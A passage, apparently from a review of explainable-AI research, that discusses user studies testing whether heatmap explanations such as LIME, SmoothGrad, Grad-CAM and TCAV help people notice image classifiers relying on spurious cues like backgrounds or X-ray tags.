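| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image. With the first two kinds of map, people rated the faulty model clearly lower than the sound one, although some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Every tester saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how well they would have done without them. The test photographs for the faulty model also had the substituted backgrounds, which some people may have noticed without the heatmaps' help.

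The testers rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one trained on random labels, mainly because they could see without a heatmap that the predicted breeds were wrong. An explanation matters most when a model's predictions look right but are made for bad reasons.

The same paper did include LIME in an automatic test. A network had learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds, sky for birds and bamboo for dogs. Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marked only the background. LIME's maps had a structural similarity to the ideal of 0.59, close to the gradient's 0.62. Integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.70, yet its maps were the least helpful to the human testers. The two experiments used different networks and photographs, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that LIME's maps would help people just because they marked the right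 place.

### Spotting a single wrong answer

Even a sound model makes mistakes, and a user may want an explanation to show which answers to doubt. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied whether explanations do this, using 950 participants and four methods: Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. The study did not include LIME or occlusion.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For bird photographs explained with Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so people may simply tend to accept what a computer tells them.

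The other task is harder to pass by agreeing with everything. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species, without the names, and chose the one they thought was correct. They scored 71.2% when the network's answer was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the maps were almost no use when users most need help.

Studies of doctors show a similar gap between liking an explanation and benefiting from it. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians generally rated heatmaps favourably, but that the most rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of cases correctly on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. Of the decisions they changed because of an explanation, 31% were changed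 for the worse or to another wrong answer.

The medical evidence on LIME is mostly about confidence. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites Hassan and colleagues' 2024 review of 52 articles, which concluded that LIME helped clinicians interpret a model's decisions and made them more confident in them. More confidence is an improvement only if the model is reliable. In the husky study, LIME was meant to reduce people's confidence in a faulty model.

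### Asking whether an explanation feels right

A study can easily measure something other than faithfulness. For example, Tan and colleagues showed ten participants photographs that the network had classified correctly and asked how well each explanation matched their intuitive understanding. GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96.

Tan and colleagues asked participants a better question about photographs that the network had misclassified, which was how much the explanation helped them understand the model's behaviour and find the reason for the error. LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42, a much larger gap. But participants were still rating how well they felt they understood, and nobody checked whether the reasons they found were the real ones.

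Recent studies still often measure agreement with human judgment. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven heatmaps, none of them from LIME or occlusion. The rankings measure how well the maps match human attention, which is a reasonable aim but differs from testing whether they help people notice a faulty model. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gave its 200 participants a task with a right answer. They saw heatmaps made for a hidden text prompt and had to name the object each map was about. This tests whether people can read a map but doesn't show whether the map is faithful to the model.

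### Confirming a fault and discovering one

A radiologist who suspects that a network relies on the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray knows what to check, but an engineer who has never thought about tags must first notice the problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared these situations by telling only some of its 200 participants about possible false cues. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5.

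Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. One was SmoothGrad, the only heatmap. Another was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with examples. The third lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. LIME and occlusion were not among them. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
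|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who used TCAV and had been told what to look for rejected the faulty model. Among people who hadn't been told, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so these people had become unsure about the model but had not noticed the fault.

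This seems to contradict the husky study, where students hadn't been told about the snow either, but that study used LIME and a different audience, and its students saw two revealing mistakes among only ten photographs. In practice, someone has to choose which images to explain. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag, ten chosen at random will include a tagged one only about 18% of the time. Explanations of the untagged X-rays may look normal, because neither LIME nor occlusion can highlight a tag that isn't there.

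For text, the SP-LIME procedure picks a small set of documents whose explanations together cover as many of the important words as possible, and it helped people choose the better classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for future work because a superpixel belongs to one photograph, whereas the same word can recur in many documents.

To confirm a suspicion, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain the suspected cue, for the class the cue is supposed to indicate. Even then, a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it. When they gave tagged images to sound models that ignored the tag, the gradient maps still had a structural similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to a map marking only the tag. Occlusion may be less prone to such false alarms, since covering something the network ignores should change the output only through the network's reaction to the patch,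 but the study didn't test occlusion. None of the gradient methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the cue.

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a certain cue, such as a tag, can test this more directly, without a heatmap, by adding the cue to images that lack it and counting how often the prediction switches to the associated class. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm that their faulty models were faulty. They called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

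Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about hidden faults than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each planted cue, then trained a separate program to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. Given heatmaps for simple drawings of shapes, the program classified new networks correctly 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for heatmaps as a whole, not for LIME or occlusion in particular. The program was also trained on 70 networks with the same planted cue, an advantage that an engineer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have.

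Other researchers look beyond single heatmaps to find unsuspected faults. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that groups the heatmaps of many images and picks out unusual clusters. It exposed a classifier that recognised horses by the photographers' watermarks, though a person still has to judge whether each cluster reflects a fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces predictions back to the training data. In its example, a network classified a sheep as a cow. Grad-CAM could not show why, because the network had learned to identify sheep by a red patch that this photograph lacked. The most influential training image, a sheep with the patch, revealed the cause.

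*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that searches for a classifier's biases. The agent lists several possible biases, such as a preference for white dogs, runs experiments on the classifier and revises the list based on the results. It can still find only the faults it tests for, but it can test for many more than a person looking through heatmaps can.
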